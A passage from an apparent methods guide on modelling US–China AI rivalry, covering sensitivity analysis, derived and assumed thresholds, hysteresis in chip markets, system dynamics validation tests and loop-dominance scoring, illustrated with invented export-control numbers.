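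Ambiguity grows with the number of links because each new link can open many new paths, and the more paths there are, the more likely it is that some have opposite signs. If every node influences every other, five paths lead from one node to another in a four-node graph, and 109,601 in a ten-node graph. When Dambacher and colleagues scored an earlier model of the food web in Narragansett Bay, on the US east coast, no response scored above 0.31 and the average was 0.10. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (2011), Novak, Wootton and colleagues conclude that at about 25 pairwise interactions, uncertainty about indirect effects is too great for reliable prediction unless the weights are very accurate. A map of AI geopolitics with a few dozen links has at least that many.

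### Sensitivity analysis

If an analyst has weights, the simplest check is to vary them one at a time. Suppose the three weights, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, could each be 0.1 higher or lower.

| Weight that varies | Net effect on capability |
|---|---|
| Controls → investment | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| Investment → capability | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Denial | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| All three together | −0.30 to +0.12 |

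No single change makes the controls backfire, so the result would look robust in a one-at-a-time test. But if all three weights are off by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction, capability rises by 0.12 points. That combination is plausible, because an analyst who is too optimistic about the controls would probably err in the same direction on every link.

Global sensitivity analysis varies the weights together. Lavin and Giabbanelli give each link a high and a low value, run the map for every combination and calculate how much of the variation in the outcome each link causes, alone or with others. The three weights above require eight runs. The denial link causes about 62 per cent of the variation, investment → capability about 23 per cent and controls → investment about 16 per cent. The total slightly exceeds 100 because the small joint effect of the last two links is counted twice. Experts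 in a workshop should therefore spend most of their time on the denial link.

Lavin and Giabbanelli applied the method to three published maps with 8, 14 and 25 links. Depending on the map, 42 to 50 per cent of the links each accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the chosen outcomes. When every node counted as an outcome, that share ranged from 0 to 44 per cent. The unimportant links were hard to guess, and in a map of a security system they included two that led directly to the outcome. The result gives some support for ignoring up to half the weights, but a link also looks unimportant if the range of values tested for it is too narrow, which happens when experts agree on a wrong number.

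The number of runs doubles with each additional link. The map with 25 links took 28 hours on a computer cluster, and one with 66 would need more than 70 quintillion runs. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) shows that, for systems near equilibrium, testing the extreme values of the weights is enough. If a response has the same sign at every combination of extremes, it has that sign everywhere in between. Suppose both catch-up weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and the denial weight between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst case for the controls is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.01, so the controls work throughout these ranges and the experts don't need to agree on exact values.

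Drawing the weights at random takes less work, but the result is easy to mistake for the probability that export controls backfire. If each of the three weights is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the controls backfire in 25 per cent of draws. If the upper limit is 2, they backfire in 45 per cent. The first figure is low mainly because multiplying two weights below 1 gives a smaller number, which weakens every path with more than one link.

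### When structure matters more than weights

Modellers often answer criticism of their weights by arguing that a graph's structure matters more. Dambacher and colleagues call structure "of overriding importance". Their tests support this where most of the terms in a response have the same sign, but not where the signs are split. In Koslicki and Novak's food chain, all the terms in a response have the same sign, because only one path leads from any species to any other.

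Giordano and Altafini identify another case in which the signs determine all the responses: every loop in the graph is reinforcing, each node can reach every other, and the system has a stable equilibrium. Without the denial link, the export-control example would have this structure, and a lasting tightening of controls would raise capability for any weights that give a stable equilibrium. A result can therefore hold for all such weights only because the analyst left out a balancing loop.

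Weights also matter less if some outside law constrains them. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, derived weights from the body sizes of predators and prey, which produced many weak links and a few strong ones. For webs of a given size, adding links then made the responses more predictable, whereas earlier work with arbitrary weights had found the opposite. Geopolitics has no known counterpart to body size, so an analyst can't assume that the many weak influences in a map will have little effect on the outcome.

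Leaving out weak links by hand can have a similar effect. Tam, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a "sweet spot" of model complexity for qualitative models*, turned a numerical model of the sea off Nova Scotia, with 28 components including the fishery, into six signed graphs. One kept every link, and the others dropped links below 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of full strength. The graph with all the links gave mostly mixed signs and usually agreed poorly with the original model. Simpler graphs did better, with the best cut-off at 40 to 50 per cent for changes in fishing and 10 to 30 per cent for changes in plankton. Some of this agreement means little, because most components in the simplest graphs didn't respond at all. Tam and colleagues also needed the weights to know which links to drop.

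Some questions can be answered with much rougher weights than others. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* reports that small errors in the weights cause large errors in the predicted response of a single species, but that order-of-magnitude estimates are enough to predict whether the whole system returns to equilibrium. In the export-control example, the rounds of tightening and response die out whether the disputed weight is 0.5 or 0.7, so the two analysts who disagree about whether the controls work can still agree that these loops won't make the controls escalate without limit.

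Novak and colleagues found that even badly estimated weights predicted responses with more certainty, on average, than signs alone. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* found that some weights in food webs need more careful estimates than others. In the export-control example, the weights on the links from capability to threat and from threat to controls can't change whether tighter controls raise or lower Chinese capability, as long as the system settles. To answer that question, an analyst should research how much denial sets back Chinese developers and how much Chinese investment helps them, rather than how strongly Washington reacts.

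## Thresholds: assumed, derived and left unspecified

In the export-control example, tighter controls raise Chinese capability instead of lowering it once *ab* exceeds *d*. That point is a threshold, a value beyond which a system's behavior changes in kind. People who write about AI rivalry often refer to thresholds, such as the point where a race can no longer be stopped or a rival can no longer catch up. The strength of such a claim depends largely on where the threshold came from.

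A modeller can write a threshold into a model by hand. Suppose a simulation of the export-control example contains the rule "if perceived threat passes 80 points, Washington bans all chip sales". Every run that passes 80 will show a sudden break, but the break is not evidence that Washington has such a limit, because it results from a rule the modeller wrote.

A derived threshold follows from equations that don't contain it. The condition *ab* > *d* came from adding up the effects along two paths, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute one of the paths or its strength.

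Other thresholds appear only in the text that accompanies a model. A claim such as "Past this point the race cannot be stopped" may be true, but running the model can't support or undermine it if no equation contains or implies that point. Readers can check whether the model has such a threshold by running it just below and just above the supposed value and seeing whether its behavior changes in kind.

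### Can the limits keep up?

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme on the risks of AI, built a small model that contains a derived threshold. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* describes it as a contest between a self-reinforcing capacity and a limiter that holds it back, such as AI capability and regulation. The team reports the result in words. Capacity levels off only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. The following equations are one form that reproduces this result:

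G = K − L

dK/dt = aG

dL/dt = cG

*K* is capacity, *L* is the amount of capacity that the limits can hold in check, and *G* is the gap between them. The expression dK/dt means the rate at which *K* changes. Each unit of gap adds *a* units of capacity a year and *c* units of limits. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives the change in the gap:

dG/dt = (a − c)G

If *c* is below *a*, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays at its starting value, G₀, and capacity rises by aG₀ every year. If *c* is above *a*, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off after a total rise of aG₀/(c − a). The table uses invented numbers, with a starting gap of 10 and *a* at 0.3.

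| c | Rise in capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 96 | 804 | Exponential growth |
| 0.3 | 15 | 30 | 60 | Steady growth |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 14.7 | Levels off at 15 |

The threshold is at *c* = *a*, although no rule in the model sets it there. It doesn't depend on the starting gap. A gap of 20 would double every number in the table, but each row would keep its pattern. The team found the same in its own model, where variables other than the ratio of the two rates changed the graph's scale but not its shape.

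To use the threshold, an analyst has to know which side of it the world is on. Suppose the analyst's best estimates are 0.3 for *a* and 0.5 for *c*, but *a* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and *c* anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. In the best case, capacity rises by 4.4 units and stops. In the worst case, *a* is 0.4, *c* is 0.35 and capacity grows without limit. The best estimates suggest that capacity will level off, but the ranges are too wide to be sure.

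Waiting for more data may not help much near the threshold. If *a* is 0.3, capacity grows exponentially without end when *c* is 0.29, but eventually levels off 300 units above its starting level when *c* is 0.31. After five years, capacity has risen by 15.4 units in the first case and 14.6 in the second, and few measures of AI capability or regulation are precise enough to detect that difference. The team left a systematic test of its own parameters for future work, citing limits of time and tools.

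The threshold also depends on the form of the equations. In the equations above, the limits never weaken, but in practice companies lobby against rules and public concern fades. If the limits lose 5 per cent of their strength each year, the third equation becomes dL/dt = cG − 0.05L, and capacity can no longer level off. Whenever the limits catch up, erosion reopens the gap and capacity grows again. With *a* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5, capacity eventually grows by about 5 per cent a year. Doubling *c* slows this growth to about 2 per cent, but no value of *c* stops it, so the threshold no longer exists.

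### When does a lead become permanent?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, derives a threshold for a larger question: when does an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a human can, become a lasting economic one? His model, published by RAND, follows a leading and a trailing bloc of countries. In its simplest version, chips are plentiful, capital adjusts quickly and the leader's initial head start has faded. Two leads then drive each other:

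change in technology lead = β × deployment lead − p × technology lead

change in deployment lead = ρ × technology lead − q × deployment lead

Deployment means how widely the economy uses AI. The number β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The trailing bloc closes the technology gap at rate *p*, by copying for instance, and the deployment gap at rate *q*. (Sytsma writes these two rates as negative numbers.)

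To find the threshold, suppose the deployment lead stays at 1 until the technology lead settles at β/p, where its two terms cancel. That technology lead can sustain a deployment lead of βρ/(pq). If this is more than 1, the lead grows with each round, so the threshold is βρ = pq. Sytsma concludes that a lead can become self-reinforcing even if the technology spreads to rivals and AI does not improve itself.

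The threshold changes when chips are scarce. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", sets β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and both catch-up rates, *p* and *q*, at 0.15. βρ is then 0.08 and *pq* is 0.0225, so with plentiful chips the lead would grow. But chips limit deployment in this case, so the condition is instead that the leader turns its extra income into chip capacity quickly enough. The leader doesn't, and the gap closes in the long run. An analyst would therefore have to know which constraint binds before choosing a threshold to watch.

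Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. Sytsma says these effects have no empirical precedent and draws each at random from 0 to 1. This choice largely determines which side of the threshold the simulations fall on. If the technology gap would halve in five years and the deployment gap in four, *pq* is about 0.024, and the product of β and ρ exceeds it in 89 per cent of random pairs. Even with the fastest catch-up rates Sytsma allows, the product exceeds *pq* in 65 per cent of pairs. He also lets *p* become negative, which happens in five-eighths of draws from his range. In these draws a technology lead causes further growth in the lead, so it always grows.

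About 76 to 80 per cent of Sytsma's simulations diverged, depending on the scenario. This is a share of the sampled combinations, not a probability. Sytsma presents the results as patterns under idealised conditions, not forecasts. He also notes that if the trailing bloc caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing endlessly.

### Hysteresis

In a system with *hysteresis*, reversing the cause of a change does not undo the change, or undoes it only after the cause has fallen far below the threshold at which the change began. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* gives the example of shallow lakes, which can be clear and full of water plants or murky with algae under identical external conditions. Feedback within the lake maintains whichever state it is in.

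Export controls could work like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese developers prefer foreign chips by 60 points because the chips are better and all the software runs on them. Controls make foreign chips harder to get, and each point of controls offsets a point of that preference, so developers switch to domestic chips when controls pass 60. Once everyone uses domestic chips, programmers write software for them, which makes them more attractive by 40 points. Developers will then go back only if controls fall below 60 − 40 = 20. The table follows one sequence of policies from left to right.

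| Added appeal once domestic chips are standard | Controls at 50 | Raised to 70 | Cut to 50 | Cut to 30 | Cut to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Foreign | Domestic | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| 40 points | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign |
| 70 points | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Domestic |

In the middle row, with controls at 50 points, the market uses foreign chips before the tightening and domestic chips after it. In the bottom row, Washington couldn't restore the old market even by lifting every restriction. All three rows have the same tightening threshold of 60, so an analyst who knew only that number couldn't tell whether crossing it was a temporary or a permanent mistake.

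A delay can look like hysteresis. Developers with five-year contracts for domestic chips will keep buying them for some time after controls loosen, then go back to foreign chips. To tell a delay from hysteresis, an analyst needs to know what keeps developers on domestic chips. Contracts expire, but the stock of software written for those chips may keep growing, which could make the switch last.

*Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* estimates separate tipping points for the shift into a new state and the shift back. It advises using them as diagnostic signs that a shift is possible, not as predictions of what will cause one in a given ecosystem. The model has no explicit time dimension, so it can't predict when a shift will happen.

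A shift that looks permanent may also reverse. *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long‐Term Studies* describes reefs in the Seychelles that went through two marine heatwaves about 20 years apart. After the first, some reefs recovered their coral and others became dominated by seaweed. One of the seaweed reefs returned to coral after the second heatwave.

### Searches for thresholds in data

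Ecologists have looked for thresholds far more systematically than students of geopolitics have. The largest search, published in 2020, combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and species loss. If thresholds were common in ecosystems, responses should become much more varied once the pressure was strong enough to push some ecosystems across them. The responses might also split into two clusters, one for ecosystems that had crossed a threshold and one for those that hadn't.

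| Test | Meta-analyses that showed it |
|---|---|
| Response changes as pressure increases | 23 of 36 |
| Variation in responses changes with pressure | 8 of 36 |
| Responses split into separate clusters | 0 of 36 |

Even in the second row, only three of the eight cases fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbes. In three others variation increased only at the very highest pressure, and in two it decreased. Overall, responses grew gradually with pressure and differed widely at every level. Some were very large even under weak pressure, and a manager who watched only for a threshold would miss them.

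The ecologists also tested their methods on simulated data in which they had planted thresholds. The methods detected the thresholds in clean data but missed them when the data included modest random variation. The search is therefore good evidence that thresholds are hard to locate, but weak evidence that they are rare.

Critics replied that pooling many ecosystems would blur thresholds that lie at different points in each. They cited field and experimental evidence of sudden shifts in particular ecosystems. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* makes a similar case from sediments, which record several past ecosystem reorganisations that short experiments could not capture. The critics added that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even if nobody knows where it is. In experiments, people who knew that a shared resource had a threshold tended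 to cooperate and stay clear of it.

The original group answered that people in those experiments had been told the threshold existed, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know. It also suspected that the published examples were a biased sample, because a study that finds no threshold is hard to publish. It added that limits tend to become targets. When scientists give a range for a safe catch, for example, governments set fishing quotas near the top of it.

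Two years after the search, its leader and several other researchers examined why the dispute remained unresolved. In *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022) observe that each side in such debates keeps publishing cases that support it. Policymakers can then pick whichever result suits their other interests and still claim to follow the science. The researchers also criticise their field for giving more prominence to demonstrations of a theory than to investigations of when it holds.

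Both points apply to AI geopolitics, where the data are much worse. The United States and China have only one rivalry over advanced AI, and nobody can rerun it with stronger controls. Ecologists with 4,601 measurements still disagree about whether thresholds can be found, so analysts can't locate one for an arms race from a few years of chip exports and policy announcements.

### What a usable threshold needs

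To act on a threshold, an analyst needs a variable, a unit, a value with a range, and an observation that would show the system had crossed it. Most thresholds proposed for AI lack at least one of these.

The AI Safety Camp team puts every quantity in its main model on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capabilities, 1 means "full AGI", and the team sensibly warns that many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. But the scale has no unit, so nobody can say whether today's best systems are at 0.4 or 0.8, or whether going from 0.4 to 0.5 is as large a step as going from 0.8 to 0.9. The team also describes AI systems that copy themselves without human help as a potential point of no return. People could observe such copying, but the team doesn't specify how much would be too much.

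Sytsma quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". This defines the threshold by its result, so two analysts could agree on every fact about chips, models and armies and still disagree about whether a country had crossed it. Only an attempt at domination would settle the matter. Sytsma objects that such definitions rest on deeply uncertain assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and he prefers to ask whether the gap between the blocs is self-reinforcing.

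He uses an assumed threshold alongside his derived one. A simulation counts as an extreme case if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. He says the exact number doesn't matter, and lowering it to 50 raises the share of extreme cases by only about one percentage point.

| Threshold | Variable and unit | Value and range | Observation that would show it crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
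| Capacity outgrows its limits | Ratio of two yearly rates | 1, but the rates are unmeasured | A widening gap, if capacity and limits had a common unit |
| Sytsma's self-reinforcing lead | Product of two feedback strengths | Up to about 0.11, depending on catch-up rates | A lead that keeps growing after the head start ends |
| Sytsma's extreme case | Ratio of incomes | 100, chosen for convenience | National income statistics |
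| "Full AGI" | Capability, without a unit | 1, without a range | No stated test |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Several advantages, without a unit | None | Domination itself |

The 100-fold income gap is the easiest threshold to check, but also the most arbitrary. The two derived thresholds are better justified, but they depend on quantities that nobody knows how to measure. A derivation is still useful in practice because it shows what to measure. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from use, not only how capable the best models are.

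Suppose an influence graph scores each node up to 1 and marks capability above 0.7 as dangerous. In the export-control example, capability scored either 1 or 0.48 depending only on the squashing function, so the same graph could place it inside or outside the danger zone. Unless something in the model changes at 0.7, the threshold only labels the output.

A threshold range can also be too wide to use. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* discusses a proposed planetary boundary for biodiversity, which lay between 30 and 90 per cent of the original number of living individuals. Much of the Earth's land has already fallen below 90 per cent, the cautious end of that range, but most ecosystems still function. Either the damage is delayed or the limit was too strict, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A threshold therefore needs both a number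 and an observed change in the system's behaviour.

AI policy proposals face the same requirement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes the most serious case for a pause as a coordinated slowdown "triggered by agreed risk thresholds". Governments could agree to that wording and then disagree about whether a particular AI system had triggered the slowdown.

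The hysteresis example has the same defect, because nobody can measure a "point" of controls. A better version would use domestic chips' share of the computing power that Chinese data centres add each year. An analyst might argue that programmers start writing for domestic chips first when this share reaches about 50 per cent, with a range of 40 to 60. The analyst could test this after Washington loosens the controls. If the share stays above 60 per cent once existing contracts have run out, and foreign chips are available at competitive prices, the market has probably crossed the threshold. If the share falls back to its level before the controls, the market hasn't crossed it. These numbers are also invented, but trade and procurement records could prove the claim wrong.

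## Testing whether a loop exists and drives the outcome

To show that the catch-up loop drives the rivalry over AI chips, an analyst has to establish that each of its four links exists, that a change has time to travel all the way round the loop within the period under study, and that the loop explains the behaviour better than other causes do. Analysts sometimes treat evidence for a single link, such as a rise in Chinese investment after the controls, as if it established all three.

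Each link needs its own evidence because the links depend on different people's decisions. Beijing and Chinese companies decide whether to invest more in response to controls, while officials in Washington decide whether to tighten the controls in response to a perceived threat. Sometimes a written rule provides direct evidence of a link. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain before the First World War, whose policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Where no such rule exists, a comparison can help. If the controls raised Chinese investment, it should have risen more for the kinds of chips they cover than for other kinds.

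The second question is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing needs one year to fund new factories, the factories need four years to produce chips, and Washington needs one year to notice and another to change its rules. A full circuit then takes seven years. The controls began in October 2022, so the loop could not close before late 2029, and any tightening before then must have another cause. If officials react as soon as they see the factories going up, that is a different loop, with an arrow from investment straight to perceived threat, and the analyst should draw and test that one instead.

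### Two lines that rise together

Suppose that American and Chinese spending on AI both grow by 30 per cent a year. A race could produce this pattern, but so could commercial demand. If customers in both countries want better AI, developers in both will spend more, even if neither country responds to the other. Commercial demand would then be a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two quantities move together when neither affects the other.

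In the commercial explanation, each country's spending grows by 30 per cent a year. In the rivalry explanation, each country reacts only to the other's spending. Every year the United States adds 60 per cent of China's spending to its own, and China adds 15 per cent of America's. If the United States starts at 100 and China at 50, both explanations give the same figures in every year. The last two columns show what happens to China's spending if the United States freezes its own after year 3.

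| Year | US, no freeze | China, no freeze (both explanations) | China after US freeze, commercial demand | China after US freeze, rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 220 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 286 | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| 5 | 371 | 186 | 186 | 176 |
| 6 | 483 | 241 | 241 | 209 |

Without the freeze, we could not tell the explanations apart, however much data we had on the two lines. Smith describes this as an identification problem in research on arms races. Exponential growth in both countries' arms may come from their reactions to each other, from pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from a third country that worries them both.

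The freeze separates the explanations because it disturbs only one country, but the difference doesn't appear until the second year and is then only about 5 per cent, which errors in the spending figures could easily hide. The test could also mislead if American companies stopped spending because customers everywhere had lost interest in AI. Chinese spending would then slow down as well, and the rivalry explanation would look right when it was wrong. If one country's spending rises a year before the other's, that is also weak evidence of rivalry, since demand may have reached that country first.

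A failed statistical test can mislead in the opposite direction. Before the freeze, American and Chinese spending move in perfect step, so a regression cannot separate China's reaction to the United States from its own momentum. Finding no significant reaction would reflect this limit of the data and wouldn't show whether China reacts. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, argue for treating such single-equation tests as tests of whether the data are useful. To decide whether a variable matters, they prefer to test how it affects the behaviour of the whole model. This is a sensible way to choose which links to research, but it can't show that a link exists outside the model.

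### The standard tests

In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published 17 tests for system dynamics models. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, by Zagonel and Corbet, quotes George Richardson's worry that the list is so daunting that many modellers may use none of it. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, orders a selection of the tests so that modellers check a model's structure first and compare its output with history only if the structure passes.

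He starts by checking each equation against what people know about the real system, without running the model. Units have to match, and the modeller may not make them match with a scaling factor that has no real-world meaning. Many influence graphs fail this second condition. In the weight matrix used earlier, a factor of 0.7 converts points of perceived threat into points of controls. The units balance only because the analyst made up the factor and both kinds of point.

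Extreme conditions can also expose a bad equation. If the severity of controls always falls by 0.7 points when the threat falls by one, a collapse of Chinese AI would push severity below zero. The equation needs a minimum of zero, because a negative value would mean that Washington was subsidising chip sales to China.

The next tests involve running the whole model. The modeller can set a quantity to an extreme value and check whether the result is believable, or find which numbers the model is most sensitive to and check whether the real system would be equally sensitive to them. If a modified version of the system existed in the past, such as an earlier embargo on a different technology, the modeller can make the same change to the model and see whether it still behaves like the real case.

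In a boundary adequacy test, the modeller adds a factor the model left out and checks whether the conclusion changes. The four-node export-control example fails this test, because tightening controls led to further tightening in the original model but partly reversed itself once corporate lobbying was added. Commercial demand is another obvious factor to add, for the reasons given above.

Barlas compares a model with history only as the last step, and he compares patterns, such as trends and the length of cycles, instead of individual values. For a one-off episode, such as a single boom and bust, he considers standard statistical tools practically impossible to apply and recommends comparing features of the graphs by eye. The rivalry over AI chips is such an episode. Barlas also objects to the usual significance tests, which start from the hypothesis that the model matches reality. Failing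 to reject that hypothesis is weak support for the model, and with few data it is almost guaranteed.

Some tests are more worth the effort than others. Zagonel and Corbet cite a comparison by Wakeland and Hoarfrost in which sensitivity analysis, though popular, took a lot of effort and brought relatively little benefit. Checks of structure, units and boundaries did better. Wakeland and Hoarfrost acknowledged that their measures were somewhat subjective, but the result fits Sterman's warning about model boundaries.

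### Wrong models that fit

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas showed that a good fit proves little. He built a computer model of an epidemic and treated it as reality. Recovered people lost their immunity after a while, which produced waves of infection about 32 months apart, and population growth added a rising trend. He then built three models with deliberate mistakes and compared each with the "real" number of visibly contagious people.

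The first model had no population growth loops. Barlas replaced them with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month, as a modeller might after mistaking births for immigration. The model's curve matched the simulated reality almost as well as a second run of that reality with different random noise. But the two diverged when he set the recovery time so high that nobody recovered. In the simulated reality, cases rose sharply and then declined steadily, because the visibly sick had no children and the population shrank. The model showed long, mild waves on a rising trend, because its inflow continued regardless of who was sick.

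Barlas's second model contained a worse error, permanent immunity, which broke the loop that caused the waves. Barlas still got waves of the right kind by raising population growth and adjusting most of the other numbers, but they now came from new people entering the susceptible population. The model passed the ordinary comparisons with history, but halving the fertility rate stretched its waves from 35 months to 60, whereas in reality halving the rate only made the trend less steep. A third model, with many small simplifications, also reproduced the history but failed when nobody recovered.

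Barlas could mark these models right or wrong because he had written the system they were meant to represent. Nobody has seen what China would do under a total embargo, so an analyst of export controls must rely on experts to anticipate it, and the experts may share the modeller's mistake. The tests can still show where two models that fit the data equally well differ, so the analyst knows what evidence to look for.

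Whether a model fits the data is a poor test of its structure. In *The validation of sociocybernetic models*, van der Zouwen (1997) found that models with completely different structures can generate the same path over time, and that minor changes to starting values and coefficients can produce very different paths from the same structure.

### Knocking out a loop

To find out what a loop does in a model, the analyst can break one of its links, run the model again and compare the results. When Barlas set births and deaths to zero in his simulated reality, the trend disappeared but the waves continued, so the growth loops had caused the trend but not the waves.

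The link to break must belong only to the loop in question. In the export-control example, cutting the link from perceived threat to controls would disable both loops, but cutting the link from controls to investment disables only the catch-up loop. With the invented gains used earlier, 0.4 for the catch-up loop and −0.3 for the denial loop, the results are:

| Active loops | Where a one-point tightening ends up |
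|---|---|
| Catch-up and denial | 1.11 points |
| Denial only | 0.77 points |
| Catch-up only | 1.67 points |
| Neither | 1.00 point |

Removing the catch-up loop lowers the result by 0.34 points, and removing the denial loop raises it by 0.56. These effects sum to a rise of 0.22, but removing both loops lowers the result by 0.11 because the loops act on each other's output. A knock-out can therefore show that a loop matters, but not how much of the outcome each loop accounts for. It also models an unlikely world in which Beijing doesn't respond to the controls at all.

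### Loops That Matter

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, take a different approach. They leave every loop in place and calculate how much each one contributes to the change at every moment of the run. The modelling software Stella now includes their method, which starts with a score for each link:

link score (x → z) = |Δ<sub>x</sub>z / Δz| × sign(Δ<sub>x</sub>z / Δx)

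Here Δx and Δz are the changes in the cause and the effect during one time step, and Δ<sub>x</sub>z is the change in z that x alone would have produced. The first part of the formula gives the size of the contribution, and the second gives the link's polarity. If x or z doesn't change, the score is zero. Two further formulas turn link scores into a comparison of loops:

loop score = product of the scores of all links in the loop

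relative loop score = loop score / sum of the absolute scores of all loops

Schoenberg and colleagues call a loop, or a set of loops, dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the stocks during the chosen period.

In the export-control example, capability is the only node with two incoming links. Every other node has one, and that link scores 1 whenever the node changes. Each loop's score therefore equals the score of its link into capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Washington tightens the controls every year and that denying chips removes 4 points of capability each time, while domestic investment adds more each year.

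| Year | Added by investment | Removed by denial | Net change | Catch-up score | Denial score | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 20% and −80% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 39 | −40 | 49% and −51% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 3 | −2 | 60% and −40% |

In year 6, for instance, investment adds 6 and the net change is 2, so investment's link scores 6/2 = 3. The denial loop dominates in year 2 and the catch-up loop in year 6, so the loop that drives the rivalry can change during a single run.

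The method reproduces the accepted explanation of a well-known case, the spread of a new product by word of mouth. In a simulated market of a million people with one initial buyer, the reinforcing loop of recommendations dominates at first. The balancing loop, in which the product runs out of new customers, takes over when growth starts to slow. Just before then, the relative scores are 51 per cent for recommendations and −49 per cent for the shortage of customers. One time step later, their sizes are reversed.

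### What the scores leave out

In year 4 of the table, the two effects nearly cancel out, so the scores become very large even though capability barely changes. If investment had added exactly 4 points, capability would not have changed and both scores would have been zero. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (Schoenberg and Eberlein, 2020) gives the example of a population in which deaths exactly match births. The software reports no loops, although both processes continue at full strength. The same could happen with a stable balance of power between two countries, and an analyst might conclude that a stalemate involved no feedback when two strong loops were maintaining it. One remedy is to disturb the model slightly and see which loops respond.

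Relative scores also leave out causes outside the loops. Suppose that in year 6 commercial demand adds another 20 points to Chinese capability. The net change is now 22 points, and the two loop scores fall to 0.27 and −0.18. But their relative scores are still 60 and −40 per cent, because the calculation compares loops only with one another. The catch-up loop would still score 60 per cent even though it contributed only 6 of the 26 points added. Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly for models with strong outside drivers. Relative scores also don't show how much the system is changing. *Measuring the change in behavior of a system with a single metric* (Schoenberg, Eberlein and Davidsen, 2024) adds a separate measure for that.

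The original version also had a technical flaw, which Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein found and fixed in *Improving Loops that Matter*. A link's score could depend on how the modeller drew the flows, even when the models were mathematically the same. Suppose a stock's inflow rises from 5 to 10 and its outflow from 4 to 5. The outflow's link scored 1 if the modeller drew two separate flows, but 0.25 if the modeller combined them into a single net flow. The revised formula gives 0.25 in both cases.

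Their other example shows a limit of any loop-score formula. Crowding raises deaths in one model of an animal population and lowers births in a second. The population follows exactly the same curve in both, but the births loop has a smaller share throughout the second model. An analyst with data only on population size could not tell which shares were right. Loop scores explain how a model behaves, and this explanation applies to the real world only if the model has the right structure.

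Simplified diagrams create a further problem, because one arrow may stand for several paths with opposite signs. To detect this, Schoenberg and Eberlein calculate

confidence = |r − |b|| / (r + |b|)

where r and b add up, over the run, the scores of the strongest positive and the strongest negative path. A value of 1 means that all the paths have the same sign. At 0.99 or below, the software colours the arrow grey to show that its sign is unclear. If one arrow from controls to capability replaced both paths in the export-control example, the three years in the table would give a confidence of about 0.01. A grey arrow is a useful warning, and hand-drawn diagrams have no equivalent.

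Large models contain too many loops to compare, so the software has to search for the strongest ones. Forrester's model of urban decay has 43,722,744 loops, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020). A high score doesn't guarantee that a loop matters. In a model of economic cycles with 494 loops, Schoenberg and Eberlein found four that together made up 8.9 per cent of the total score but formed two pairs that cancelled out at every moment.

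The older *eigenvalue methods* break the behaviour of a linear model into simple patterns of growth, decay and oscillation. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how fast it grows, fades or swings. The analyst calculates how much a small change in one loop's gain would alter that eigenvalue. These methods have the advantage that they can analyse a model at equilibrium if it is close to linear, but they require smooth equations. To apply them to a model of service quality, Rogelio Oliva had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed the simulation's results.

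Another family of methods measures each loop's effect on one stock at a time, and *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020) extends this to loops with several stocks. Different methods can give different results for the same model. In a model of a company's inventory and workforce, Loops That Matter and the eigenvalue method attributed the oscillations mainly to one large loop, while the one-stock methods showed dominance switching repeatedly between that loop and a smaller one. A published claim that a loop is "dominant" should therefore include the method used.

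### Arms races as a test case

Researchers have tested one geopolitical loop for decades. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model of an arms race has two:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h
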